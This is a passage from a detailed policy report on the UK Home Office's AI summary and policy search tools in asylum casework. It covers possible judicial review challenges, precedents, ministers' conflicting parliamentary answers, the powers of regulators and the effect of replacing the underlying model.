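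Adjudicators would take over from judges. The version of UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* that reached the Lords would require senior adjudicators to have at least two years' legal practice or comparable experience, but it sets no such requirement for executive adjudicators. The Home Secretary would appoint the authority's chair and its first chief executive, who would appoint the adjudicators. Claimants could still appeal to the Upper Tribunal; Dingley says this would be on a point of law.

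The authority would have to aim to be fair, independent and quick in handling cases. It would also have to consider that it "operates as a key part of the immigration and asylum system". Ministers would have a duty to uphold its independence and not to use special access to adjudicators to influence particular decisions.

Amnesty International UK opposes the change, the Electronic Immigration Network reports in *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*. Amnesty objects that adjudicators need not be lawyers, even though immigration law is getting more complicated. It also objects that the authority would be part of the immigration system the Home Office runs, and that the Home Secretary would have a role in appointing its senior officials and, indirectly, its adjudicators. The present tribunal belongs to the judicial system, and the Home Secretary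 does not appoint, train or oversee its judges. Amnesty adds that the reasons given for the reform, a smaller backlog and more removals, are the Home Office's own objectives. Dingley questions whether one party to an appeal should appoint and employ the people who decide it.

The government's case is mainly about capacity. The Home Office argues in its impact assessment, *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), that recruiting from a wider pool would give the authority more decision-makers than the tribunal has judges, so they could decide more appeals, more quickly, without losing fairness or independence. According to Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*, a minister told the Lords in June that the decision-makers would be "entirely independent of the Executive" and put the backlog at over 151,000 cases. But the impact assessment rates the overall effect of the appeals reform as "Uncertain"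 because the plans for running the authority are incomplete.

Both arguments matter for AI errors. A faster appeal would help the teacher, and an adjudicator without a law degree could read question 142. Legal skill matters more when a claimant asks for an undisclosed summary or argues that a fact is not a new matter. Independence matters most when an adjudicator must decide that the Home Office's account of an interview is wrong. The Bill's promise of independence helps, but it would be more convincing if the department's own minister did not appoint the people at the top.

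Speed could also create new problems. The Bill provides for "claim notices", a process for late claims and rules on how lateness affects credibility. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, warns in its briefing page *Immigration and Asylum Bill* that claim notices could bring back a form of the detained fast track, which the Court of Appeal found systemically unfair. A shorter timetable also leaves less time to discover that seemingly late evidence was given in the interview.

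Another change would shorten the time between a failed appeal and removal. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026) would let the Home Office warn people that it intends to remove them at least five working days before their appeal rights run out. It could then remove them at any time in the following six months, once it had given them their departure details. A claimant who obtained her AI summary only after losing her appeal might have very little time to use it.

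The authority will need its own procedure rules. These could require the Home Office to file any AI summary with the interview record, so that the claimant and the adjudicator could compare the two before the hearing.

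## How the tools could be challenged by judicial review

A tribunal judge can allow the teacher's appeal but cannot rule on whether the Home Office may use the summary tool. A court could rule on that in a judicial review. By early December 2026, no claim about either tool, and no letter threatening one, was publicly known. Such a letter may still exist, because the two sides exchange their first letters in private.

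The Open Rights Group announced no court action in its October report, but it commissioned the March opinion partly to show campaigners how to question government AI "through dialogue or litigation". It has already taken the Home Office to court over the immigration exemption in data protection law.

### From the first letter to permission

In England and Wales, a claimant normally starts with a letter before claim. It identifies the decision, explains why she thinks it unlawful and asks for the information she needs. The Home Office normally has 14 days to reply. Her lawyer can use the letter to ask whether the caseworker generated an AI summary and whether the caseworker opened the interview record, and to request a copy of any summary. Getting the summary through an access request under data protection law could take three months.

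The claimant must file for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim first arose. The parties cannot agree to extend this limit, but a judge can extend it for a good reason.

The three-month time limit is a serious problem for anyone who wants to challenge the rollouts themselves. The Home Office gave the summary tool to all caseworkers on 27 April 2026, so the limit passed in late July, 11 weeks before the October report. The limit for the policy search tool passed in 2025. A campaign group could argue that the department revealed its sampling results and marking criteria too late for an earlier claim, but a judge would have to accept that excuse.

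A refused claimant is better placed, because she can challenge her own refusal. In Badmus (2020), a case about pay for people working in immigration detention, the Court of Appeal treated the time limit as starting when the policy first affected the person suing. The Home Office may also make a new decision that a group could challenge. For example, replacing the model behind the tools without new tests would arguably give the group fresh grounds.

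Anyone who seeks judicial review must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which a refused claimant plainly has. Judges often accept campaign groups with relevant expertise, but in 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, which has very broad aims, had no standing to challenge pandemic-era public appointments. The Open Rights Group has a much closer connection to this subject. It still could not easily rely on Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, because the Human Rights Act reserves those claims for victims. A group could avoid this difficulty by suing together with a refused claimant.

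The claimant then needs permission from a judge, who reads the papers and decides whether she has an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. If the judge refuses, the claimant can usually ask for a short hearing. The Upper Tribunal handles most judicial reviews of individual immigration decisions, but a challenge to the whole system would more naturally go to the High Court.

### What the duty of candour could bring out

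Freedom of information law has been a slow way to learn about the tools. In October 2025 the Open Rights Group asked the Home Office for technical descriptions of the tools and its guidance to caseworkers. The Home Office replied in February 2026, after a complaint to the regulator. Allen, Masters and Jackson found little of substance in the reply.

In a judicial review, the Home Office owes the court a duty of candour. It must explain fully and fairly how it made the decision, including facts that damage its case. It does not have to hand over every document, but the court can order it to produce particular ones if it needs them to decide the case fairly.

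In HM (2022), the High Court found that the Home Office had breached its duty of candour. The department had at first denied having a policy of seizing phones from people who arrived in small boats, but later admitted that it had one. The court also ruled the policy unlawful.

The grounds of a claim about the AI tools would affect what information came out. If a claimant argued only that the Home Office should have told her about the summary, the department could admit that it had not, and the judge might decide that the prompt was not needed. If she argued that the department made inadequate enquiries before the rollout, it would have to explain its testing. The papers recommending the rollout would be central, and if the claim also covered the department's continued use of the tool, the marked forms from the 203 summaries would be too.

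The prompt would matter most to an argument that the tool leaves out evidence by design. An instruction to keep every summary to one page, for example, could explain why long accounts lose details. If the Home Office raised its security objections again in court, it could describe the prompt in a witness statement, ask the judge to let only the lawyers see it, or claim public interest immunity, which allows a court to withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. Allen, Masters and Jackson say they cannot immediately see how publishing the prompt would create the risks the department describes.

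Even if disclosure succeeded, the public might not learn the test results. Lawyers generally cannot use documents disclosed in one case for other purposes until someone reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing. If the Home Office settled before such a hearing, the results could stay confidential.

### Why a refused claimant may have to appeal first

Courts treat judicial review as a last resort, so a judge will normally refuse permission if the claimant has a suitable appeal, as most refused asylum claimants do. The tribunal can hear the teacher's evidence and find that he needs protection, which a judicial review court would not do. The tribunal has no power to rule on the summary tool, but that alone does not exempt him from this rule, because his appeal can still put right the harm to him.

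The rule is a weaker obstacle for two groups. One is claimants whose cases the Home Office has certified as clearly unfounded, who have no appeal. But the court may not need to consider AI in their cases, because it can set aside the certificate if an appeal might have succeeded, without asking why the caseworker missed the evidence. The House of Lords' decision in ZT (Kosovo) (2009) left courts little room to uphold a certificate if they think the claim is arguable.

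The other group is claimants who have had an interview and are waiting for a decision. Such a claimant could ask for any AI summary and the chance to correct it. If the Home Office refused, she could seek judicial review, because no appeal would be available yet. This would test the fairness argument quite directly. The department would reply that her claim was premature, since she might be granted asylum anyway, and that she could appeal if she was refused. Her case would be much stronger if she already knew of a serious error in the summary.

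UK Parliament's text of the Immigration and Asylum Bill, sent to the Lords in November, would restrict court challenges at a later stage. If a decision of the new appeals authority can be appealed to the Upper Tribunal, people could question it only through that appeal or the authority's own power of review. In UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), the Green MP Siân Berry proposed deleting this clause, and the Conservatives Chris Philp and Matt Vickers proposed removing the appeal to the Upper Tribunal as well. The text sent to the Lords contains neither change. The clause covers the authority's decisions, so it would not prevent challenges to the Home Office's decision to use the tools.

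### Proving that the summary made a difference

Suppose a woman's refusal letter doesn't mention a detention that appears in the interview record but not in the AI summary. The shared omission is good evidence that the caseworker relied on the summary. But the caseworker could say in a witness statement that they read all 50 pages of the record and gave the detention little weight. The woman might struggle to disprove this, because judges in judicial review mostly work from written statements and seldom allow cross-examination.

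She can partly answer this with Ermakov (1996), a homelessness case in which the Court of Appeal warned against letting officials supply new reasons after someone has sued. A judge may distrust an explanation that was not in the decision letter. A computer log showing that the caseworker never opened the transcript would be better evidence, and her lawyer should ask for it in their first letter to the Home Office.

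A claimant who proves an unlawful error may still be refused a remedy. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the court must refuse one if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. It can refuse permission to bring the claim for the same reason. The court can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

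The test would defeat only some claims about the tools. If the caseworker disbelieved the woman because of an inconsistency that the summary had introduced, the Home Office would find it hard to show that she would very probably have lost anyway. If the letter also gave a separate, sound reason, such as a change of government that had removed the danger, she could well lose. The test is especially likely to defeat a claimant who complains only that nobody told her about the summary. If she obtains it and finds no mistakes, the Home Office can argue that telling her earlier would have changed nothing.

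If the rollout were challenged, the Home Office would argue that it would have introduced the tool even if it had tested it better. It would have to persuade a judge that this was highly likely, and the failure rate in the live sample makes that harder. In Plan B (2020), the Court of Appeal warned judges not to use this "highly likely" test to decide the merits of government policy themselves. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

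### The problem of challenging a whole system

A campaign group would have to overcome the rule in A (2021) that a policy is not unlawful merely because some officials may misapply it. This rule gives the Home Office a strong defence, since its official instruction is to read everything. Department-wide logs could weaken that defence if they showed that most caseworkers who used the tool opened the transcript for only five minutes, because the group could then argue that the system itself led them to ignore evidence. That argument would be hard to sustain if most spent 45 minutes on the transcript.

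The Home Office can also stop an individual claim from becoming a test case by withdrawing the refusal and promising a new decision, usually before the court hears the claim. The claimant then has what she asked for, and the court will usually decline to settle a question that no longer affects her. In Salem (1999), an asylum seeker's case about benefits, the House of Lords said that courts should hear such claims only if there is a good public interest reason, such as the existence of many similar cases. A campaign group that had joined the claim could argue that the issue affects every other claimant.

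Cost makes a legal challenge harder. The loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill. A group that loses at the permission stage normally pays only for the department's initial written response, but the bill grows quickly after that. The court can cap a claimant's liability in a public interest case, but only after granting permission, and the cap does not cover the claimant's own legal fees.

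Refused claimants may qualify for legal aid, which also largely protects them from having to pay the Home Office's legal costs. Legal aid generally pays their lawyers for the work of bringing the claim only if the court grants permission, which discourages claims based only on suspicion. A lawyer could take the case with much more confidence if they had a copy of the AI summary and a refusal letter that repeated a mistake in it.

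### The visa-sorting case

The closest precedent, a challenge to a Home Office algorithm called the streaming tool, ended without a judgment. The tool graded visa applications red, amber or green and directed them to officials. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity represented by the lawyers Foxglove, brought the challenge in June 2020. According to HuffPost UK, JCWI said that applicants from a secret list of suspect nationalities were more likely to get a red grade, face extra checks and be refused.

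The claim relied on the Equality Act and on irrationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the claimant's barristers, describes JCWI's argument that the method was flawed because applicants from a listed nationality were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list. JCWI also argued that the tool's grades encouraged officials to look for evidence that confirmed them.

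JCWI asked the court to declare the tool unlawful and to order the Home Office to stop using it "pending a substantive review of its operation" (quoted in Statewatch, *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, 2020). On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool that Friday. It promised equality and data protection assessments, and a redesign by 30 October.

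JCWI described the outcome as the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system and said that the Home Office "effectively concedes the claim", the Electronic Immigration Network reported. But the government wrote in its letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary "accepts the allegations in your claim form".

The letter is legally right. No judge ruled on discrimination or irrationality, so the case set no binding precedent. The Court of Appeal's ruling on police facial recognition in Bridges, which came a week later, is far more useful as legal authority. The visa case still shows that the Home Office may abandon a tool within about two months of a claim, before it has to defend the tool at a hearing. ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* reports that the campaigners wanted to find out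 what the algorithm was and what it did, but a settlement was unlikely to tell them everything. The settlement also did not end the use of software to sort visa applications, since the department now has a registered tool that sorts visitor applications by likely complexity.

A challenge to the asylum tools would be harder than JCWI's challenge to the visa tool. The visa tool used nationality as an input, so JCWI could attack it as discriminatory by design. A claimant who argued that the asylum summary tool worked less well for some nationalities would need evidence from its results. The visa tool also labelled applicants, while an AI summary recommends no outcome. Many people refused visas have no full appeal, so the Home Office could less easily argue that they should appeal instead of seeking judicial review. Asylum claimants' best advantage is that a wrong decision can do them far more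 harm than the loss of a visit, which leads judges to examine the decision more closely.

### Other cases about Home Office software

The English-test cases show that people who challenge software one refusal at a time can win individually without discrediting the evidence as a whole. In 2014 the testing company ETS used voice recognition software, followed by human listeners, to look for people who had sat tests for others. It classified 58% of about 58,000 British tests as invalid, and the Home Office relied on its findings to refuse or cancel visas. In SM and Qadir (2016), the Upper Tribunal criticised the evidence and found that two students had not cheated. In DK and RK (2022), after hearing more evidence about the method, the tribunal held that the Home Office's case was strong enough that the students had to answer it.

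Asylum claimants, unlike the students, do not initially know what the software has produced about them. However, they do have the interview record, and can use it to prove a summary wrong much more easily than a student can prove whose voice is on an old recording.

Campaigners have also targeted Home Office tools that are more like the visa tool. In 2023 the Public Law Project announced legal action over software that selects couples for sham-marriage investigations. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes several more Home Office systems, including Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which ranks cases for officials to work on. A tool that ranks people is easier to challenge for discrimination than one that summarises their words, because a lawyer can compare the rankings.

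### What a court could order

The remedies differ most in what they would do for people whose claims the Home Office has already refused.

| Remedy | Effect on the tools | Effect on claims already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing one refusal | None directly | The Home Office decides that claim again and may refuse it again |
| Declaration that claimants must have notice or a copy | The Home Office would be expected to change its practice | Other refusals stand, but claimants can cite the ruling |
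| Order to carry out a specific duty, such as an equality assessment | Use may continue while officials do the work | None directly |
| Temporary suspension before the full hearing | Caseworkers stop using the tool for now | None |
| Quashing the decision to introduce a tool | Use stops unless the Home Office makes a new, lawful decision | Refusals do not automatically fall |

To get the tool temporarily suspended, the claimant must show that she has a serious case and that the risk of leaving it in use until the full hearing outweighs the disruption of suspending it. The Home Office would point to its backlog, but it would struggle to argue that it could not cope without the summary tool, since caseworkers decided claims without it until April 2026. A judge might prefer to hold a quick full hearing instead, or accept a promise from the Home Office to have specialists check the summaries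 in certified cases.

A successful challenge to the tools may not overturn past refusals. After judges struck down earlier fast-track appeal rules, some people argued that every decision made under them was void. In TN (Vietnam) (2021), the Supreme Court disagreed and required each person to show that their own appeal had been unfair. By the same reasoning, a refused claimant would probably have to show that the AI summary had affected their own claim. Since 2022, courts have also been able to delay a quashing order's effect or limit its effect on past decisions.

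A claimant with an appeal under way could use the ruling to ask for the summary of her interview. One who had lost her appeal could send the Home Office a newly disclosed summary as further evidence, and the department would have to consider whether it amounted to a fresh claim. But both would first have to learn about the ruling. An order requiring the Home Office to write to everyone whose interview it had summarised would therefore help far more people than a declaration alone, and the department should be able to find them from its records.

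Judicial review rarely leads to compensation, and a win on procedural grounds may stop the use of a tool only temporarily. If the Home Office lost because its equality testing was inadequate, it could test the tool properly and reintroduce it. That might still be a good result for claimants, because there would then be evidence to support the tool's use.

### How lawyers have responded

Allen, Masters and Jackson have published the most detailed legal case against the tools, but its caveats would help the Home Office in court. They base their conclusions on public information and describe most of the problems as risks. They leave unlawful delegation aside for now, but say that evidence of how caseworkers use the tools in practice could change this. In comments reported by EIN, Allen and Masters focused on transparency, and said it is "extremely difficult" to ensure that decisions are lawful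 and fair without it.

A first claim would probably be strongest if it argued that the Home Office should tell claimants about the summary, because that argument relies on a fact the department admits. It would be harder to argue that caseworkers ignore evidence, since only the department can supply the facts needed. The Open Rights Group's June briefing said only that the tools "could be unlawful".

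Foxglove has the most relevant experience, having won the withdrawal of the visa tool. Writing for the group in 2025, Campbell compared the asylum tools directly with that one, warning that a language model trained on the internet could bring its prejudices into asylum summaries. He also gave the Home Office some credit for running trials and publishing its evaluation before a wider rollout. A government barrister would cite these steps against a claim that the department had failed to make enquiries. The comparison is weaker than Campbell suggests, because the visa tool's alleged feedback loop depended on refusal rates being fed back into the algorithm, and nothing published indicates that asylum outcomes are fed back into the summary tool.

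In June 2026, Foxglove joined more than 60 organisations in writing to Norris about separate software that would estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces. The American digital rights group EFF, which also signed, says the Home Office plans to use it from 2027. Lawyers can prepare a challenge to that software before the three-month limit starts to run, but it is too late to do so for the rollout of the summary tool.

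## How ministers, Parliament and regulators responded

There is no known court case over either tool, so the Home Office has had to defend them mainly to MPs, journalists and two watchdogs. Ministers have disclosed a lot, but some of their answers contradict each other. The borders inspector, who may investigate next, can only recommend changes.

### The case ministers made for the tools

Ministers first presented the tools as a way to get through the backlog. On 29 April 2025, the day the Home Office published its evaluation of the pilots, Angela Eagle told the radio station LBC that the department could cut the time caseworkers spent searching country policy notes by nearly half. Byline Times (2025) reports that the government had also briefed journalists on a saving of "44 years of time". That figure is consistent with the pilots, in which the two tools together saved about an hour per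 case. At 1,600 working hours a year, 44 years is about 70,000 hours, or an hour on each of 70,000 cases. This calculation assumes that caseworkers use both tools in every case and save as much time as the pilot users did.

Ministers made this case in answer to some early questions in Parliament. In December 2025 an MP asked whether the Home Office had considered using AI to reduce the backlog, and Norris replied that the two tools would improve efficiency without replacing any part of the decision. When asked in March 2026 about the "potential merits" of AI in processing asylum claims, he cited the pilots' time savings.

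The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, according to WIRED's report as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The summary tool can have contributed little to this, because caseworkers had it for only nine weeks of that year. The policy search tool was available for almost all of the year and may have helped. But appeals rose sharply, so some people who left the Home Office's queue will have joined the tribunal's.

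### The questions from March to August 2026

Ribeiro-Addy and Denyer began asking questions in March 2026, the month the Open Rights Group published the March opinion. The group said its work had informed Ribeiro-Addy's questions, but the answers are the Home Office's account, and ministers are responsible for their accuracy. Academics were also trying to interest MPs in the subject. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, from the London university SOAS, advertised a seminar at Portcullis House, where many MPs have offices, and argued that describing the tools as aids "understates their true impact".

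Ministers answered at least 14 written questions about AI in asylum casework between late March and early June. The Open Rights Group says the two MPs had asked 11 by August, so other members were evidently asking too.

Several of the answers contained the same text. When one MP asked how the Home Office checked the accuracy and political neutrality of the information in the tools, Norris described user testing, training and a feedback inbox, but did not mention neutrality. He gave an identical reply to a question about whether claimants would be told that AI was involved in their cases. He answered that question in the last line, where he said the department did not give claimants such details. When an MP asked whether anyone had carried out or planned an independent audit, Norris began his reply with the staff training package.

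In another answer, on 13 April, Norris confirmed that the Home Office had no standard operating procedure for the policy search tool, nine months after giving it to every caseworker. He also disclosed that the department had set up the inbox for reporting problems only after the tool went live. Without a procedure, it is unclear whether caseworkers have to record that they used the tool, or what they should do if its answer seems to conflict with the country policy note.

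Norris told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen complained in June that caseworkers did not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker can read a 50-page transcript without checking the summary against it line by line.

The MPs also sent the minister two letters. Norris replied on 22 June and Turley, who succeeded him in July, on 7 August. In their replies, which revealed more than most of the written answers, the ministers cited the monthly check on decisions as the safeguard and confirmed that the department did not specifically tell claimants about AI.

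### Where the answers conflict

The table sets out the clearest contradictions about how far the Home Office had got with the tools, and how it was checking them.

| Subject | One answer | Conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the summary tool in mid-April | Norris, 20 April: one of two tools "in use" | The same reply: "not yet been rolled out operationally" |
| Whether the summary tool was live on 28 April | Norris: it had "become operational" on 27 April | Norris, the same day: it "has not yet been operationalised" |
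| Maturity of the policy search tool | Norris, 13 April: "fully rolled out" | Home Office, quoted by Illingworth: both tools "still in early deployment and iteration" |
| Monitoring | Norris, 21 April: "comprehensive monitoring is in place" for the AI tools | Norris, 28 April: the summary tool's arrangements are "being set out" |
| Testing of the policy search tool | Norris, 28 April: testing by specialists "continues" | Turley, August, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network: testing has stopped |

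The contradiction on 28 April looks like poor coordination. One of the two replies contains "as of today 27/04", so officials had drafted it the day before, and they may have drafted the other even earlier. Each could have been accurate when written. An MP who read both that day could not have told whether caseworkers were using the summary tool on real claims.

The Home Office has changed its account of how mature the tools are and has used that account to resist scrutiny. In July 2025 it refused to release the data protection assessments because, it said, the tools were at an early stage. That same month, every caseworker got the policy search tool. The department later gave much the same reason for having no independent audit. The description may be fair, since software in general use can still change often, but that would be a reason to audit the tools more than once.

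Ministers have made large claims about training but given little detail. Norris called the training on the policy search tool "comprehensive". In July 2026, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint told the Bishop of Sheffield in the Lords that new caseworkers receive nine weeks of initial training and support through a mentoring framework, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about training for asylum application caseworkers* (2026). Yet 44% of the caseworkers in the borders inspector's survey had received no mentoring. The framework may not reach every caseworker, though the position may have improved since the survey in 2025.

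The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Open Rights Group found further contradictions about training and testing between ministers' answers and the Home Office's freedom of information responses. The training material would resolve most of them and show whether the department warns caseworkers about omissions, but it has refused to release the material.

### What the Home Office refused to release

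The Home Office has given several reasons for withholding information about the tools. It cited policy-making, confidentiality and personal information for the pilot papers, security for the summary tool's prompt, and its suppliers' ownership for the training data. In 2025 it also refused to give Foxglove an equality assessment, according to Computing.

Cost was the most common reason for refusal, given for five of the ten freedom of information requests that Illingworth counts. A government department can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than 24 hours of staff time, which the rules price at £600. It can do so without showing that the information is sensitive or that withholding it serves the public interest. The department must help the person narrow the request, but it can add together the costs of similar requests that the same person makes within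 60 working days. A campaign group may therefore wait months to get a few documents. Some of the requests may have been too broad, but if the department would need more than three days of staff time to find basic facts about how it uses a tool, it may not be tracking those facts itself.

In its wider report on AI in immigration, published on 27 October, the Open Rights Group complains that officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests for information. The reasons reported for the two asylum tools are more ordinary, and some are easier to challenge. Someone refused on cost grounds can narrow their request, and the argument that policy-making needs protection usually weakens once the department has put the policy into practice.

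### The reaction to the October report

After the October report, the Home Office told WIRED, as it usually does in its defence, that caseworkers make the decisions, and added that it had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations on their roll out". It told the Guardian, which was covering the wider report, that AI "does not replace or automate the role of human decision-makers". In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes from the two statements, the department neither disputes nor explains the 22% failure rate at first review.

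The Home Office had also promised new evaluations before. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment in its 2025 research note, and on 28 April 2026 Norris said that the department's analysts planned follow-up work "in due course". On 23 October Illingworth noted that the department had published an evaluation of the pilot but not of the rollout. Four days later the Home Office was still describing publication as a commitment, and the reported statement gave no date. The contents matter as much as the date, because a second survey of users would add much less than marked results for a large random sample of summaries, including the relevance scores.

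Ribeiro-Addy told WIRED that decisions about people who had been through terrible experiences depend on understanding harm, and "I just don't think it's appropriate that machines are doing that". The Home Office would reply that its caseworkers still make these decisions. In a foreword to the wider report, quoted in Open Rights Group's *New report*, she made the narrower complaint that the department had been "reluctant to publish" documents explaining how it uses AI in asylum processing. She found this hard to understand if the department believed its policies were effective.

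Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, also wrote a foreword. He argued that asylum seekers need to know when officials have used AI and be able to challenge its output. He added, "A quicker wrong decision is not an improvement." The Home Office could meet his demand and keep both tools by sending claimants the summary, but that would not satisfy Ribeiro-Addy.

The Green MP Siân Berry also supported the report. The Open Rights Group accurately calls this cross-party criticism, but the three MPs come from Labour, the SNP and the Greens, and none is from the Conservatives, the largest opposition party. According to EIN's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, the report as a whole covers far more than asylum interviews, and its main point about the summaries is a general warning that such tools can introduce information absent from the original.

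### Who can force a change

Apart from the courts, four bodies could put formal pressure on the Home Office. They have very different powers.

| Body | What it can order | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Borders inspector | Nothing | Changes to casework, training and country information |
| Information Commission | Release of documents; changes to how the department handles personal data, including a halt; fines | Good practice |
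| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Compliance with the equality duty, through a notice that a court can enforce | Wider reforms after an inquiry |
| Select committees of MPs | No change of policy, though they can call for witnesses and papers | Any change, to which the government is expected to reply |

#### The borders inspector

The UK Borders Act 2007 sets the inspector's remit, which includes how officials make asylum decisions, whether they comply with discrimination law, when they certify claims as clearly unfounded, and the country information they rely on. Both tools fall within it. He does not normally investigate individual cases, so a refused claimant cannot ask him to correct an error in her summary. His reports go to the Home Secretary, who must lay them before Parliament but can remove passages to protect national security or someone's safety. The Home Office then publishes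 a response to the recommendations and can reject any of them.

According to Bot Mutiny, Alsherif told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering, but said it knew of the concerns about AI. It also pointed to its 2025 finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied".

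That finding matters because it comes from outside both the Home Office and the campaign against the tools. It probably concerns the policy search tool, the only one in general use in 2025. If so, it is the closest thing to public evidence of how well that tool works in practice, though it does not provide an error rate. "Varied" could mean that the tool works well for some countries and badly for others, or that caseworkers disagreed about it.

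The Home Secretary could ask for an inspection, as the Open Rights Group wants, but the inspector can also start one without being asked. The inspectorate's latest casework inspection took nine months, from its start in June 2025 to 5 March 2026, when Tuckett sent the report to the Home Secretary. If an inspection of the AI tools started in April 2027 and took as long, its report would reach her in January 2028.

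The inspector could also scrutinise the policy search tool through his reviews of the Home Office's country information. An expert advisory group helps him with these reviews and commissions specialists to examine country policy notes and responses to country information requests, the two sets of documents that the tool searches. EIN reports that the inspectorate commissioned a review of the Afghanistan material after the share of Afghan applicants who received positive initial decisions fell from 98% to 44% in a year. Alsherif and Deen want the advisory group to consider AI summaries as well. This seems sensible and fairly cheap, because an expert who has just reviewed the Afghanistan note could put typical caseworkers' questions to the tool and mark the answers.

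#### The Information Commission

The Information Commission can order a department to release information, and the High Court can treat a refusal to obey as contempt. The department can first appeal to a tribunal, and a cabinet minister can, in rare cases, override the order.

In September 2025 the ICO (2025) required the Department for Work and Pensions to disclose the AI tools it planned to put on the algorithm register. The department had withheld this information under an exemption for material a public body already intends to publish. The ruling could help anyone requesting the Home Office's draft register entries or updated equality assessments, because the Home Office also says it will publish them. But each case depends on its facts, and a firm publication date would strengthen the Home Office's position.

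The regulator has been more sympathetic to the Home Office itself. It backed the department over the impact assessments for facial matching in December 2025 and over the pilot papers in June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the regulator is now investigating the department's refusal to tell the Open Rights Group how staff use the two asylum tools and how it trained them. The policy-making exemption fits this request less well, because instructions to caseworkers about a tool they already have concern daily operations. If the regulator orders disclosure, the instructions could show whether the Home Office has written down the rule that caseworkers must read the whole transcript, and how it explains it.

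The reported investigation is about freedom of information, but the regulator's strongest powers come from data protection law. Under that law it can order an organisation to change or stop its use of personal data and can fine it up to £17.5 million, or more for some large companies. In March 2024 it used these powers to issue an enforcement notice against the Home Office over a pilot, by then finished, that had fitted GPS tags to migrants. The department had not properly assessed the intrusion into their privacy. The Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project have sent the regulator their findings on the asylum tools, but there has been no report of a data protection investigation into them.

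### What the retirement of GPT-4 would mean

OpenAI's changes to its models may alter the Home Office's tools before any watchdog does. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED in October that the company was working to improve its models' accuracy and would retire GPT-4 in January 2027.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are separate models. The Home Office will need a replacement within weeks if WIRED is right that the tools use GPT-4, the 2023 model. If they use GPT-4o, as the Open Rights Group says, OpenAI's statement as worded does not cover them. The spokesperson may have been using "GPT-4" for the whole family, or may have accepted WIRED's description of the tools.

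The retirement date that matters may be Microsoft's rather than OpenAI's, because the Home Office uses the model through Microsoft's Azure service, where Microsoft sets its own dates. Azure customers can choose whether an expiring model is automatically replaced by a newer version or stops working. With automatic replacement, the summary tool might switch to a different model without caseworkers knowing. The Home Office could end the uncertainty by naming the model and stating when it expects to replace it.

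A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, which could help claimants. It would still need testing, because the 9% and 22% figures describe summaries that earlier versions wrote. The prompt would also need retesting, because an instruction to be concise might lead one model to write shorter sentences and another to leave out a claimant's doubts about a date.

Omissions are the main reason for caution. Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. The test was informal and on another subject, but if interview summaries followed the same pattern, fewer would fail the Home Office's marking form, because factual errors fail a summary automatically and omissions do not. The department could then report that the tool had become more accurate while its summaries still left out detentions.

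The easiest test would be to run the new model on the transcripts behind the 203 summaries that specialists have already marked, then have the specialists mark both versions without knowing which model wrote which. Using the same transcripts would make the comparison more sensitive than using two separate samples. With separate samples of 203, the Home Office could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 22% to about 11%, but detecting a fall to 17% would take nearly 1,000 summaries in each sample. Seven specialists could read all 203 transcripts in about a week if each transcript took 72 minutes, the average for pilot caseworkers who worked without the tool.
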